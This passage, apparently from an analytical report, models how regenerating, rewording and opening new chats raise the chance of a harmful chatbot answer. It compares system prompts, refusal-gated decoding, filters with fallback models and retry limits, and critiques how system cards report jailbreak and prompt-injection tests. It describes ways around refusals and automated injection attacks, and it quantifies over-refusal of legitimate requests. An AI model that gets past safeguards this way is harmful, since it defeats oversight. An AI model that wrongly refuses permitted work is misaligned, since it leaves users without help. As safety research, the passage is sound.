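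Feng and colleagues extend their statistical model to this kind of mixed traffic. They suppose that each of N prompts is harmful with probability p and that harmless prompts never lead to a failure. If every harmful prompt concerns a new request, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p × θ̄)^N

where θ̄ is the average chance of failure per harmful prompt. The formula they print leaves out p, which makes it correct only when all of the traffic is harmful. The difference is large. With 1,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, and a θ̄ of 1%, the correct answer is 9.5%, but the printed formula gives nearly 100%.

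If all the harmful prompts repeat a single request, its θ stays the same throughout, and the chance becomes

1 − E[(1 − p × θ)^N]

With Beta(0.1, 9.9), this gives 6.8%, close to the 7.0% for exactly ten tries at one request. The 9.5% figure is higher because a person who keeps changing requests has more chances to land on a risky one.

But using one value of p for everybody can mislead. Suppose that each user sends 1,000 prompts, and that 1% of all prompts are harmful because 1% of users send only harmful prompts and the rest send none. If those users make a new request each time, nearly all of them get a harmful answer, and nobody else does. About 1% of all users therefore get one, but the pooled calculation gives 9.5%. It overstates how many people get a harmful answer by a factor of almost ten, and greatly understates the risk for those who seek one.

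The assumption about harmless prompts also needs checking, because a judge's false alarms add up over a user's traffic as they do over repeated draws. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless exchanges, 63% of users with 990 harmless exchanges would appear to have received a harmful answer.

### Counting by user and by message

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of users' states of mind, counted both by message and by weekly user. Comparing the two counts gives a rough check on how unevenly rare events are spread across people, but it requires the number of messages per user. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025), a news report reposted by Newsio, gives more than 3 billion user messages a day in August 2025, which is about 30 a week for each of 700 million weekly users.

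| Possible sign | Messages | Weekly users, if messages were independent | Weekly users, OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.07% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | 0.90% | 0.15% |

The third column assumes that every message from every user is equally likely to show the sign. OpenAI's estimates are four to six times lower, which suggests that relatively few people send these messages, about four a week each in the first row and six in the second. Those numbers are crude, because OpenAI's classifier may not count messages the way the news report did, and OpenAI rounded 0.01% to one digit, so the four could be anything from two to six.

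OpenAI reports that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain either those signs or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures can't go in the table because dividing one by the other would mix two definitions.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month, according to WeRSM, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. For something this rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more people without the condition than with it.

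OpenAI reports that the updated GPT-5 complied with its guidelines on 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. If the other 8% applied to these 560,000 people, about 45,000 of them would get a bad answer each week. That estimate is too high in one respect, because OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail on and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. But it also counts only one chance of a bad answer per person, which makes it too low if people send several such messages a week. The published figures don't show which problem has the larger effect.

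## Choosing interface settings that lower the risk

A provider can lower the per-user failure probability by making each try less likely to produce a harmful answer, making later tries repeat the result of earlier ones, reducing the number of tries people make, or catching people who keep trying. The first approach has the best evidence. Limits on retrying within one conversation have almost no evidence behind them, and they do little if users open another conversation.

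The settings are easier to compare on one invented population. As in the earlier example, 80% of people try once, 15% would try up to 5 times and 5% would try up to 50 times. Some of them make a request that the model should refuse. θ is 0.2% for nine in ten of these requests and 8% for the rest, so 0.98% of first tries produce a harmful answer and 2.35% of these users eventually get one. Everyone else makes a legitimate request, but one in 20 of those requests looks dangerous, and the model refuses these on 40% of tries. It therefore refuses 2% of legitimate requests on the first try, and 1.61% of the people who make them never get an answer.

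### Safety instructions in the system prompt

The system prompt goes into the model's context before the user's message, so it can change the chance of an unsafe response on every try. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how large this effect can be by comparing models with no system prompt, as a developer would reach them through the API, with the same models on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The tests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, with one message and one response each.

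| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Wrong refusals, no system prompt | Wrong refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Fable 5.1's per-response failure rate fell from 5.33% without a system prompt to 0.47% with one, a factor of 11. The model went from the least safe of the four to nearly tied for safest, so an evaluator who tested only the API would have ranked it wrongly for claude.ai users.

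Real harm may have dropped less than the number of flagged responses did. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but gave some procedural detail on how to reduce the danger. The system prompt may mostly remove borderline answers like these.

These single-response rates also limit the failure rate over several independent tries, which lies between the single-try rate and the result of the fixed-chance formula. Within ten tries, at most 4.6% of requests would fail with the system prompt, and at least 5.33% would fail without it. If the published rates are exact, the prompt must therefore help for up to 11 tries, however the risk is spread across requests. Beyond that, we would need repeated sampling to tell whether it helps.

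In the invented population, dividing every θ by 11 lowers the share of users who get a harmful answer from 2.35% to 0.33%, a factor of about 7. The reduction is smaller than 11-fold because the most persistent users try so many times that they partly offset the lower θ. For someone who tries 50 times, lowering θ from 8% to 0.7% reduces the chance of getting a harmful answer from 98% to 31%.

The claude.ai system prompt also leads the model to refuse 0.34% of the harmless but sensitive requests in the test, while the model without the prompt refused none. The prompt prevents 4.86 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests, so it causes more wrong refusals than it prevents harmful answers once legitimate sensitive requests outnumber harmful ones by more than 14 to 1. It can still be worth using beyond that point, because a wrong refusal usually does much less damage than a harmful answer and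 the person can try again. Developers who build on the API write their own system prompts and don't get this protection unless they add it.

### Temperature and refusal-gated decoding

At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model will probably refuse every time if it usually refuses a request. But a request that gets a harmful answer 60% of the time at temperature 1 will probably get one every time at temperature 0, for everyone who sends it.

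Suppose θ is 0.5% for 99 requests and 60% for one more. On the first try, sampling fails on 1.1% of requests and greedy decoding on 1%. Within ten tries, sampling fails at least once on 5.8% of requests, while greedy decoding still fails on 1%. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the failure rate for a user who keeps retrying much more than it reduces the benchmark average. This fits Larsen's finding that the share of compliant responses was no lower at low temperatures.

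*Refusal-Gated Decoding* shows the same pattern in real models. Gemma-4-12B refused 76.9% of the harmful prompts in the largest test set under greedy decoding and 75.7% at temperature 2. But 14.5% of all the prompts it refused under greedy decoding produced at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal when sampled ten times at temperature 2.

Greedy decoding makes harmless replies less varied and the regenerate button nearly useless. It also doesn't protect against rewording, because each new wording has its own greedy reply. In the best-of-n experiments, altered requests still got past models' safeguards at temperature 0. Some APIs no longer accept a lower temperature, so developers who use them can't choose greedy decoding.

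Refusal-gated decoding keeps ordinary sampling for most requests. The software first writes a greedy reply and checks after each token whether the text still matches one of a list of known refusal openings. If the text matches a full opening, the user receives the greedy refusal. As soon as it stops matching, the software discards the text and samples a reply in the usual way. Sending the same text in a new conversation also leads to the same refusal, unless small rounding effects or saved memory change the result.

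The researchers tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts. These are the shares of greedily refused prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten tries, for five of the models:

| Model | Sampling, temperature 1 | Gated, temperature 1 | Sampling, temperature 2 | Gated, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 9.6% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 6.1% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
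| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 4.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 1.5% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

At temperature 1, which is closer to what most products use, gating cut the rate by 44% to 82% in these models. The median delay for prompts the model didn't refuse rose by only about 2% to 4%.

A non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that, of 310 samples at temperature 2 for one unusual group of 31 prompts, the judges marked 104 as non-refusals and 31 as harmful. The non-refusal labels look reliable. Three of the researchers checked 50 responses, and their majority verdict matched the judges' on all 25 that the judges had called non-refusals.

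The gate fails when a refusal begins in an unexpected way, for example by changing the subject or objecting to the premise. It let through 2.5% of the refused prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.3% for Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2. If a gate missed the same shares of requests in the invented population and nobody reworded, between 0.06% and 0.48% of users would get a harmful answer. That's a best case, because greedy decoding would probably refuse each request in that population, and the gate does nothing about requests that the model answers harmfully under greedy decoding.

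Gating also preserves mistaken refusals. At temperature 2, it lowered the share of legitimate prompts that the models answered by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling. The largest drop was for Gemma-4-E4B, from 76.6% to 68.5% on one set. These figures cover a single try, so they understate the effect on people who regenerate. If the greedy response is a mistaken refusal, they will get that refusal every time.

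### Repeating a refusal or keeping it in context

A simpler way to remove the benefit of regenerating is to store the refusal and show it again whenever the same user sends the same text in the same context. This doesn't change the first try, so 0.98% of users in the invented population would still get a harmful answer. If nobody reworded their request, the total would stay at 0.98%, compared with 2.35% without the setting.

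This follows from the arithmetic, and there seems to be no published test of how users would respond. Exact matching fails if someone changes even a comma. The provider could also match similar wordings, as Deshmukh and colleagues did with story prompts, but it would then sometimes repeat a refusal to someone who had removed the harmful part of a request. It would also need to match across conversations, or starting a new chat would clear the stored refusal.

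Storing refusals makes it much harder for people with legitimate requests to get an answer by regenerating. If a request is mistakenly refused 40% of the time, a user willing to try five times currently ends up without an answer in 1% of cases. Storing the refusal would raise that to 40%. A reasonable compromise is to store refusals only for the most dangerous subjects and to tell users that rewording the request or explaining its purpose may lead to a different answer. That notice would also help people with harmful aims, so it suits subjects where mistaken refusals are common and one harmful answer does limited damage.

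The provider could instead leave the refusal in the model's input when the user regenerates, even though the interface no longer shows it. The model would still sample a new reply each time, so regenerating could still correct a mistaken refusal.

It is uncertain whether keeping the refusal in the context would lower θ. The comparison of retries in WildChat suggests it would, but the order in which people tried things could explain that result. Models also don't always stick to a refusal that is still in the context. Reviewers who read the longer test conversations for Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the simulated teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* often got worse answers by pushing back.

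### Filters and fallback models

A filter outside the model can stop a harmful exchange even when the model would have complied. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it.

When users retry, a filter protects more of them if it makes the same decision each time. Suppose a filter stops 80% of harmful answers in the invented population. If it always blocks the same 80% of requests, 0.47% of users get a harmful answer. If it decides independently on every try, 0.67% do, although the per-response failure rate is the same.

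Anthropic reports a test that shows how a filter's benefit can shrink over many tries. The test concerned prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so it isn't a measure of users retrying. An automated attacker, trained on the test scenarios, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios:

| Attacker and protection | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
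|---|---|---|
| First attacker, no injection filter | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| First attacker, injection filter | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, no injection filter | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, injection filter | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The injection filter cut successful attempts by about 78% against both attackers, but it protected only two more scenarios against the stronger one over 200 attempts. A company that reported only the percentage of attempts that succeeded would make the filter look far more protective than it was against someone who kept trying.

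A filter that blocks a request also needs something to show the user. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes requests that its cyber filter flags to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, which answers instead. If f is the chance that the filter sends a request to the older model, the chance of a harmful answer is

θ = (1 − f) × θ(new) + f × θ(old)

where θ(new) and θ(old) are the chances for the replies that each model writes. If the filter always flags a request, f is 1 and every regeneration comes from the older model. Making the new model safer then does nothing for that request.

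This seems to have happened in the coding test. With the first attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, and every successful attack went through the older Opus 4.8. paddo (2026) points out the same result in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*.

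The filter determined which requests each model received, and those it let through may have been easier to resist, so the results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the flagged attacks. Sending the same flagged requests to both models would settle the question. In a separate benchmark of fixed attacks, attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs on the fallback model and 4 of 5,471 on Fable 5.1. Fallback made no visible difference there, but five successes are too few to show a modest difference either way.

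Franco's results give some reason for concern about plain harmful requests, because Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to altered requests more often than Fable 5 did. But Anthropic points out that a harmful answer from a weaker model may also be less useful. The provider should therefore test the fallback model on the requests the filter sends to it, and measure both how many answers are harmful and how useful those answers are. For the most dangerous requests, blocking without a fallback avoids the problem.

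When the filter flags a harmless request by mistake, falling back to a weaker model is better for the user than refusing, because they still get an answer, though a weaker one. Regenerating probably won't bring back the better model, because the same text is likely to trigger the filter again. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic later announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

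The safeguards still noticeably hinder work in cybersecurity and in programming more generally. Fable 5.1 blocks harmless defensive work less often than Fable 5 did at launch, but more often than Opus 5. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than the same model with looser safeguards on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the public version still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

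### Limits on regenerating, editing and new conversations

Limiting the number of tries lowers the exponent in the formula for repeated tries but does not change θ. Product designers don't usually limit regeneration. The Cloudscape Design System guidelines set no maximum number of regenerations and recommend letting people regenerate as soon as they stop a reply midway. A user can therefore recognise a refusal from its first words, stop it and regenerate, so each try takes slightly less time.

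Products differ more in how they handle editing. Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat* and Anthropic say that an edit starts a new branch. Artificial Ideas' *For chatting with ai*, a guide on an individual's site, reports that Gemini had recently started overwriting the original message, and warns readers to verify older descriptions of Gemini's editing.

Removing the edit button affects the next try because the refusal then stays in the conversation, whereas keeping or overwriting the old branch makes no difference. MantleChat's *Edit & Resend Messages* shows that a product can restrict editing selectively, by allowing it in personal chats but not in group chats or channels. But users can still get a clean context by copying the text into a new chat, and WildChat users mostly revised their story requests in new conversations anyway.

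This movement from a restricted route to an open one is called displacement. In the invented population, a limit of three tries per conversation would lower the share of users who get a harmful answer from 2.35% to 1.33% if nobody started another conversation. If half of the people who retry started a new one whenever they reached the limit, the share would be 1.84%. If all of them did, the limit would have no effect.

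A limit that pushes people into new chats could even help them get past a refusal with less effort. In WildChat, tries after a refusal succeeded 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in a new one. If the conversation itself caused that gap, three more tries in the same conversation would have only a 20% chance of at least one success, less than one try in a new chat.

Ending the conversation has the same weakness, because the user can open a new chat or edit an earlier message. Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user, and Anthropic tells it not to if someone may be in imminent danger of harming themselves or others. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, so judging it as a limit on retries would be unfair.

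A laboratory test could show how much editing adds to the risk. Anthropic runs an automated attacker that can make 400 calls to a model, detect when safeguards block it, and go back to an earlier point to try again. Running the same attacker without the ability to go back, and then with only 40 calls, would show how much of its success comes from editing and how much from extra tries. An automated attacker doesn't behave like a typical user, but the test would show whether restricting editing can work against a determined attacker.

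### Limits across the whole account

If a rate limit counts tries across all of an account's conversations, users can't avoid it by moving to another chat. Most message limits are too high to affect people who retry by hand. GPT-5.5, for example, allows 160 messages in three hours, so someone who tries 50 times stays well within the limit.

Even professional attackers wouldn't lose much time to a request limit. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, or roughly 88 an hour. With a limit of 160 requests every three hours, that work would have taken about 122 hours on one account, and a second account would have removed the delay. Attackers can also shift work to other companies' models. Trajectory Labs obtained a working exploit in four sessions, each time with help from a second, less capable model.

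A limit on retries after repeated refusals would affect fewer people. The provider could add a delay after, say, the third refusal of similar requests on one account. In the earlier example, a ten-second try for an answer worth ten minutes made sense if its chance of success was above 1.7%. A five-minute wait before each try would raise that threshold to 52% for someone who can't do anything else while waiting. This should deter most people who weigh the value of an answer against the time it takes, but the nurse with an urgent question about a lethal dose would face the same wait. An appeal button that sends the request to a more careful model or a person would reduce that harm.

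Account-level review works through detection. The provider flags accounts that collect many refusals, and a person or another model reads the conversations and decides whether to warn or suspend the user. If each refusal leads to suspension with probability r, the chance of getting a harmful answer before suspension, with no other limit on tries, is

θ / (θ + r × (1 − θ))

When r is 1%, someone whose request has a θ of 0.2% succeeds at most 17% of the time. When θ is 8%, that limit rises to 90%, because the harmful answer usually comes before the suspension. Review is therefore most useful against people who need many tries, and it is a poor substitute for making the risky requests safer.

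In the invented population, an r of 1% lowers the share of users who get a harmful answer only from 2.35% to 2.20%. An r of 10% would lower it to 1.64%. Neither value affects people who try only once, who account for 0.78 percentage points of the total. But if a provider treated mistaken refusals the same way, it would suspend at least 0.2% of the people with legitimate requests at an r of 10%. Having someone read the conversations before any suspension would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would reduce users' privacy and take staff time.

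The value of r is unknown. Anthropic says repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of detection, but doesn't say by how much. The suspensions that helped keep commercial products out of *A Coin Flip for Safety* show that r isn't zero. But it may be much higher for a researcher sending hundreds of harmful requests than for a person with only one.

### Three settings compared

The system prompt, the stored refusal and the limit of three tries per conversation change different parts of the calculation. For the system prompt, the table uses the changes measured for Fable 5.1, which divide every θ by 11 and add 0.34 percentage points to the average rate of wrong refusals. Rewording and opening a new chat are assumed to leave the chances the same.

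| Setting | Harmful request: users who get a harmful answer | Legitimate request: users who never get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.35% | 1.61% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 0.33% | 1.89% |
| Stored refusal, nobody rewords | 0.98% | 2.00% |
| Stored refusal, half of those who retry reword | 1.67% | 1.80% |
| Three tries per conversation, nobody opens another | 1.33% | 1.66% |
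| Three tries per conversation, half of those who retry open others | 1.84% | 1.64% |

The system prompt does much better than the other two options and is the only one that protects people on the first try. It also keeps most of its advantage under different assumptions. The figure would be 0.21% if the prompt made ten out of eleven requests completely safe and left the others unchanged, and 0.36% if it left every request with the same small θ.

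The elevenfold drop and the 0.34 points come from measurements on single responses. How the prompt changes θ for each request is an assumption, as is everything about the two retry limits except the arithmetic. The legitimate requests are deliberately harder than those in Anthropic's test. The bare model refused none of Anthropic's, so requests like those couldn't show how retry limits affect people whose requests are mistakenly refused.

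For now, a provider should start with the system prompt and check its effect with repeated draws. Filters that make consistent decisions are a sensible second layer for severe harms, as long as the fallback model is safe enough for the requests it will receive. Limits within a single conversation should come last, unless the provider can show that people don't switch to another conversation.

### A randomised test in a real product

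Only an experiment with real users can measure displacement properly. The provider should assign each account, rather than each conversation, to a group, because a user could otherwise face a limit in one conversation and none in the next. Four groups would be enough to test the two retry settings: the current product, stored refusals alone, the three-try limit alone, and both settings together. If each setting works poorly alone but the two work well together, users were probably switching between rewording and opening new chats.

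Both settings take effect only after a refusal, so the software can assign each account to a test group at its first refusal. This leaves out the many people whom neither setting can affect. A test of system prompts or refusal-gated decoding has to assign accounts from the start and count everyone. Those settings change who gets a refusal, so comparing only the people who got one would compare different kinds of users.

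The main outcome should be the share of assigned accounts that get at least one harmful answer in any conversation within four weeks. The second outcome should be the share of people with a legitimate request who never get a useful answer. Graders shouldn't know which group a response came from. Researchers can also measure displacement directly from the logs. If the limit removes 1,000 tries from the conversations it covers, and the same users make 700 more tries elsewhere than the comparison group does, displacement is 70%.

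To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.35% to 1.67% at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 6,700 people per group who make a request that the model should refuse. If 2% of users make such a request over a four-week period, each group would need about 335,000 accounts. A large provider could do this easily, but a small one might have to measure tries instead, which change more often than harmful answers do.

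Every group should have at least the protection that users have now, and the provider should leave conversations about suicide and self-harm out of the test, because repeating a stored refusal could hurt someone who needs support. The test should also run long enough for people to find ways around the limits, since a setting that works in the first week may fail once users know about it. The provider still can't tell from the logs who gave up and who went to another company's chatbot. It could survey people who left, but few who wanted help with a crime would answer honestly.

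## Reporting the result

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing its safety tests. Recent cards show how the success of some attacks grows with the number of attempts, but for ordinary harmful requests in chat, the main figure is still an average over single responses.

### What current system cards report

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives the share of responses to harmful chat requests that were harmless. For prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads), it gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts: 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. The chat figure is comparable only to the one-attempt figure, so it doesn't show how much the chance of getting at least one harmful response rises as a user regenerates.

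OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has a similar mix:

| Model and test | Tries | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, harmful chat requests | One response each | Share of responses that were harmless |
| Fable 5.1, chats about influence operations | 10 conversations per scenario | Share of conversations handled well throughout |
| Fable 5.1, malicious coding requests | 10 runs each | Average refusal rate |
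| Fable 5.1, prompt injection benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| Fable 5.1, prompt injection in coding | 200 attempts per scenario | Successful attempts and broken scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra, difficult chat requests | Not stated | Share of responses that were safe |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks over several messages | A budget of n attempts | Curve showing how often all n fail |
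| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Chance of at least one success |

An average refusal rate doesn't show how many prompts the model failed to refuse at least once. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding prompts ten times each, and the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. The other 59 of the 610 runs could have come from as few as six prompts or as many as 59. Anthropic already has the ten runs for each prompt, so it could add that number to the table.

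A count of requests can be just as hard to interpret without the number of tries. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use chat queries, and got useful information on two of the dual-use queries. The result is strong if the attacker had hundreds of tries at each query and much weaker if it had three, but Anthropic doesn't give the number.

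OpenAI's test of jailbreaks over several messages comes closest to the measure needed when users can retry. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. However, the attackers read its answers and change their approach, and OpenAI ran the test without its production filters. The resulting curve therefore shows how the unfiltered model performs against a skilled attacker, and it would probably overstate how much unsafe help someone could get from ChatGPT by pressing regenerate.

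OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that were safe in its simulated mental-health conversations, so a reader can't tell how many conversations contained an unsafe message.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, so their results can be roughly compared. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5, 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's set had 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810, and the companies tested with different safeguards. It is still far more useful than comparing chat averages from two different private tests.

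Later cards cover much the same ground. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 still has separate sections on harmful requests and prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, again has a section on jailbreaks over several messages. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra later that month, lists jailbreaks but has no separate section on those over several messages. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that the November card for GPT-6.2 deals with jailbreaks in two places. Customers can compare a company's models only if the company publishes the same curve for each.

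None of the results in the table is a per-user figure, which would also need data on how people retry.

### Successful attempts and broken scenarios

In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's first attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking (reasoning before it answers) and without the filter for injected instructions, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

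The 2.68% helps predict how many attacks will succeed, and the 27 out of 40 measures how often a determined attacker eventually breaks a scenario.

One can't be calculated from the other. If every attempt had an independent 2.68% chance, the attacker would break a scenario with probability 1 − 0.9732^200, or 99.6%, and nearly all 40 would fall. The same calculation gives too high a number in Anthropic's other tests:

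| Test without injection filters | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 39.8 |
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40.0 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | about 18 |
| Computer use, Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 13.9 |
| Browser use, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 25.8 |

The browser test had ten attempts per scenario and the others had 200. All of these models had thinking switched on.

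Differences between scenarios explain at least part of the gap. If 13 of the coding scenarios were impossible to break and the other 27 each had a 4% chance of being broken per attempt, the totals would almost exactly match those for Opus 5. The browser test supports this explanation. Anthropic prepared those attacks in advance against an older model, so the attacker wasn't learning from one attempt to the next, yet the 29 successes fell in only ten scenarios. A filter passed the session to an older model in about 16% of attempts, and 21 of the 29 successes came after it had done so.

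In the coding test, the attacker can also adapt. Suppose it fails 150 times in one scenario, then finds an attack that works half the time and uses it for the remaining 50 attempts. It would succeed about 25 times, or in 12.5% of its attempts, but would have broken only one scenario. Successes would cluster like this even if all the scenarios had been equally hard at the start.

Anthropic doesn't publish the number of successes in each scenario, so outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes or predict how many scenarios a longer attack would break. If 13 scenarios are unbreakable, the attacker would have broken 27 after 2,000 attempts. But a Beta distribution with an α of about 0.42, in which no scenario is perfectly safe, fits the two published totals equally well and predicts about 35. Publishing the success counts for all 40 scenarios would help readers choose between these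 possibilities.

The two units can also rank models differently. In the computer-use test without injection filters, attacks succeeded more often against Opus 5 without thinking than against Fable 5 with thinking (3.57% versus 2.50%), but they broke four scenarios on Opus 5 and six on Fable 5. With only 14 scenarios, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. Chance could just as easily explain an odd result in the coding test, where adding the injection filter to Sonnet 5 without thinking seemed to raise the number of broken scenarios from four to seven. Only about 12 attempts succeeded without the filter and 16 with it. Anthropic gives no intervals for these results, though it does for its chat averages.

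### When many attempts are a fair test

Anthropic says these tests reflect "a deliberately permissive threat model" because the attacker trains on the same scenarios that the test uses and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

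The first reason is convincing, so readers shouldn't treat the 27 out of 40 as a forecast of real break-ins. The second depends on whether the attacker aims every attempt at the same target. Anthropic itself points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. An attacker who spreads attempts over many targets may be harder to notice than one who makes 200 attempts at a single target.

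Neither reason fully applies to chat. Someone who regenerates a refused answer is already using the product and doesn't need to guess how it is set up. The fair number of tries depends on what users do, so a report should give results for several numbers of tries and let the reader choose.

### A template, filled in for an invented model

A report on a test of repeated tries should begin with the test conditions, since the later figures mean little without them. These conditions are easy to record incorrectly. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because the default setting had changed. A report should give the settings shown in the logs rather than the ones the tester intended.

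The tester also needs to say whether the requests went through an app or the API. Anthropic explains on its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page that most Claude apps automatically send flagged requests to older models, while developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Two people testing "Fable 5.2" could therefore be testing different systems.

These entries describe an invented consumer chatbot:

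| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm | The response would help someone carry out the harmful request, even partly |
| Source of requests | 500 harmful and 500 legitimate but sensitive requests, based on real use |
| Context | The same text in a new conversation each time, with the app's system prompt and no memory |
| Temperature and reasoning | Temperature 1 with reasoning on, confirmed from the logs |
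| Safeguards | All of the app's filters on, no fallback model, no account suspensions |
| Samples | 200 responses to each request |
| Judge error | People read all 880 flagged responses and rejected 160; they found nothing harmful in 1,000 unflagged ones |
| Users counted | People who make one request of the tested kind in a month |
| Assumed retries | 85% try once, 10% up to 5 times, 4% up to 10 times and 1% up to 100 times |

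After the manual check, 720 of the 100,000 responses to harmful requests count as harmful. The results should come next, for the same numbers of tries on both sets of requests:

| Tries | Harmful requests with at least one harmful response | 95% interval | Legitimate requests refused every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72% | 0.4% to 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 1.6% to 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.7% to 5.0% | 2.0% |
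| 100 | 13.0% | 10.6% to 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Per user, with the assumed retries | 1.1% | 0.7% to 1.6% | 4.0% |

The last row weights the four rows above it by the share of users who would make that many tries:

0.85 × 0.72% + 0.10 × 2.4% + 0.04 × 3.7% + 0.01 × 13.0% = 1.1%

Retrying corrects some wrongful refusals, but a filter blocks the same 2% of legitimate requests on every try. The per-user rate of wrongful refusals stays close to the single-try rate because most people in the example give up after one refusal.

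The spread across requests needs its own table. Real results would be less tidy than these four groups:

| Harmful responses out of 200 | Number of requests | Share of all harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 1 | 70 | 10% |
| 10 | 25 | 35% |
| 80 | 5 | 56% |

Five requests account for more than half of the harmful responses and 43% of the per-user figure. If the developer made the model completely safe on those five, the per-user figure would fall from 1.1% to about 0.65%, but the rate of failure within 100 tries would only fall from 13% to 12%. Both changes matter when deciding what to fix first. The gain for real users would also depend on whether the fix worked for similar requests outside the test.

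The intervals come from resampling requests, so they account for chance in which requests were tested, but not for harmful responses the judge missed. A check of 1,000 unflagged responses found no harm, but the judge could still have missed up to about 300 harmful responses among the rest, which would raise the single-response rate from 0.72% to about 1.0%. To narrow that range, people would have to read more of the unflagged responses.

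The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the retry distribution. If 5% of users rather than 1% would try up to 100 times, with correspondingly fewer trying only once, the per-user figure would be 1.6%. A company with no data on retries should say that its distribution is a guess.

A report should also explain how each average was calculated. For Fable 5 on the prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic gives a success rate of 0.6% for a single attempt. It also gives, in the same part of the card, 1.13% for runs that the fallback model answered and 1.43% for runs that Fable 5 answered itself. Both rates are above 0.6%, so no weighted average of them can equal it. Anthropic may have given every scenario equal weight in one calculation and every run equal weight in the other, but it doesn't explain the difference.

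### Three misleading summaries

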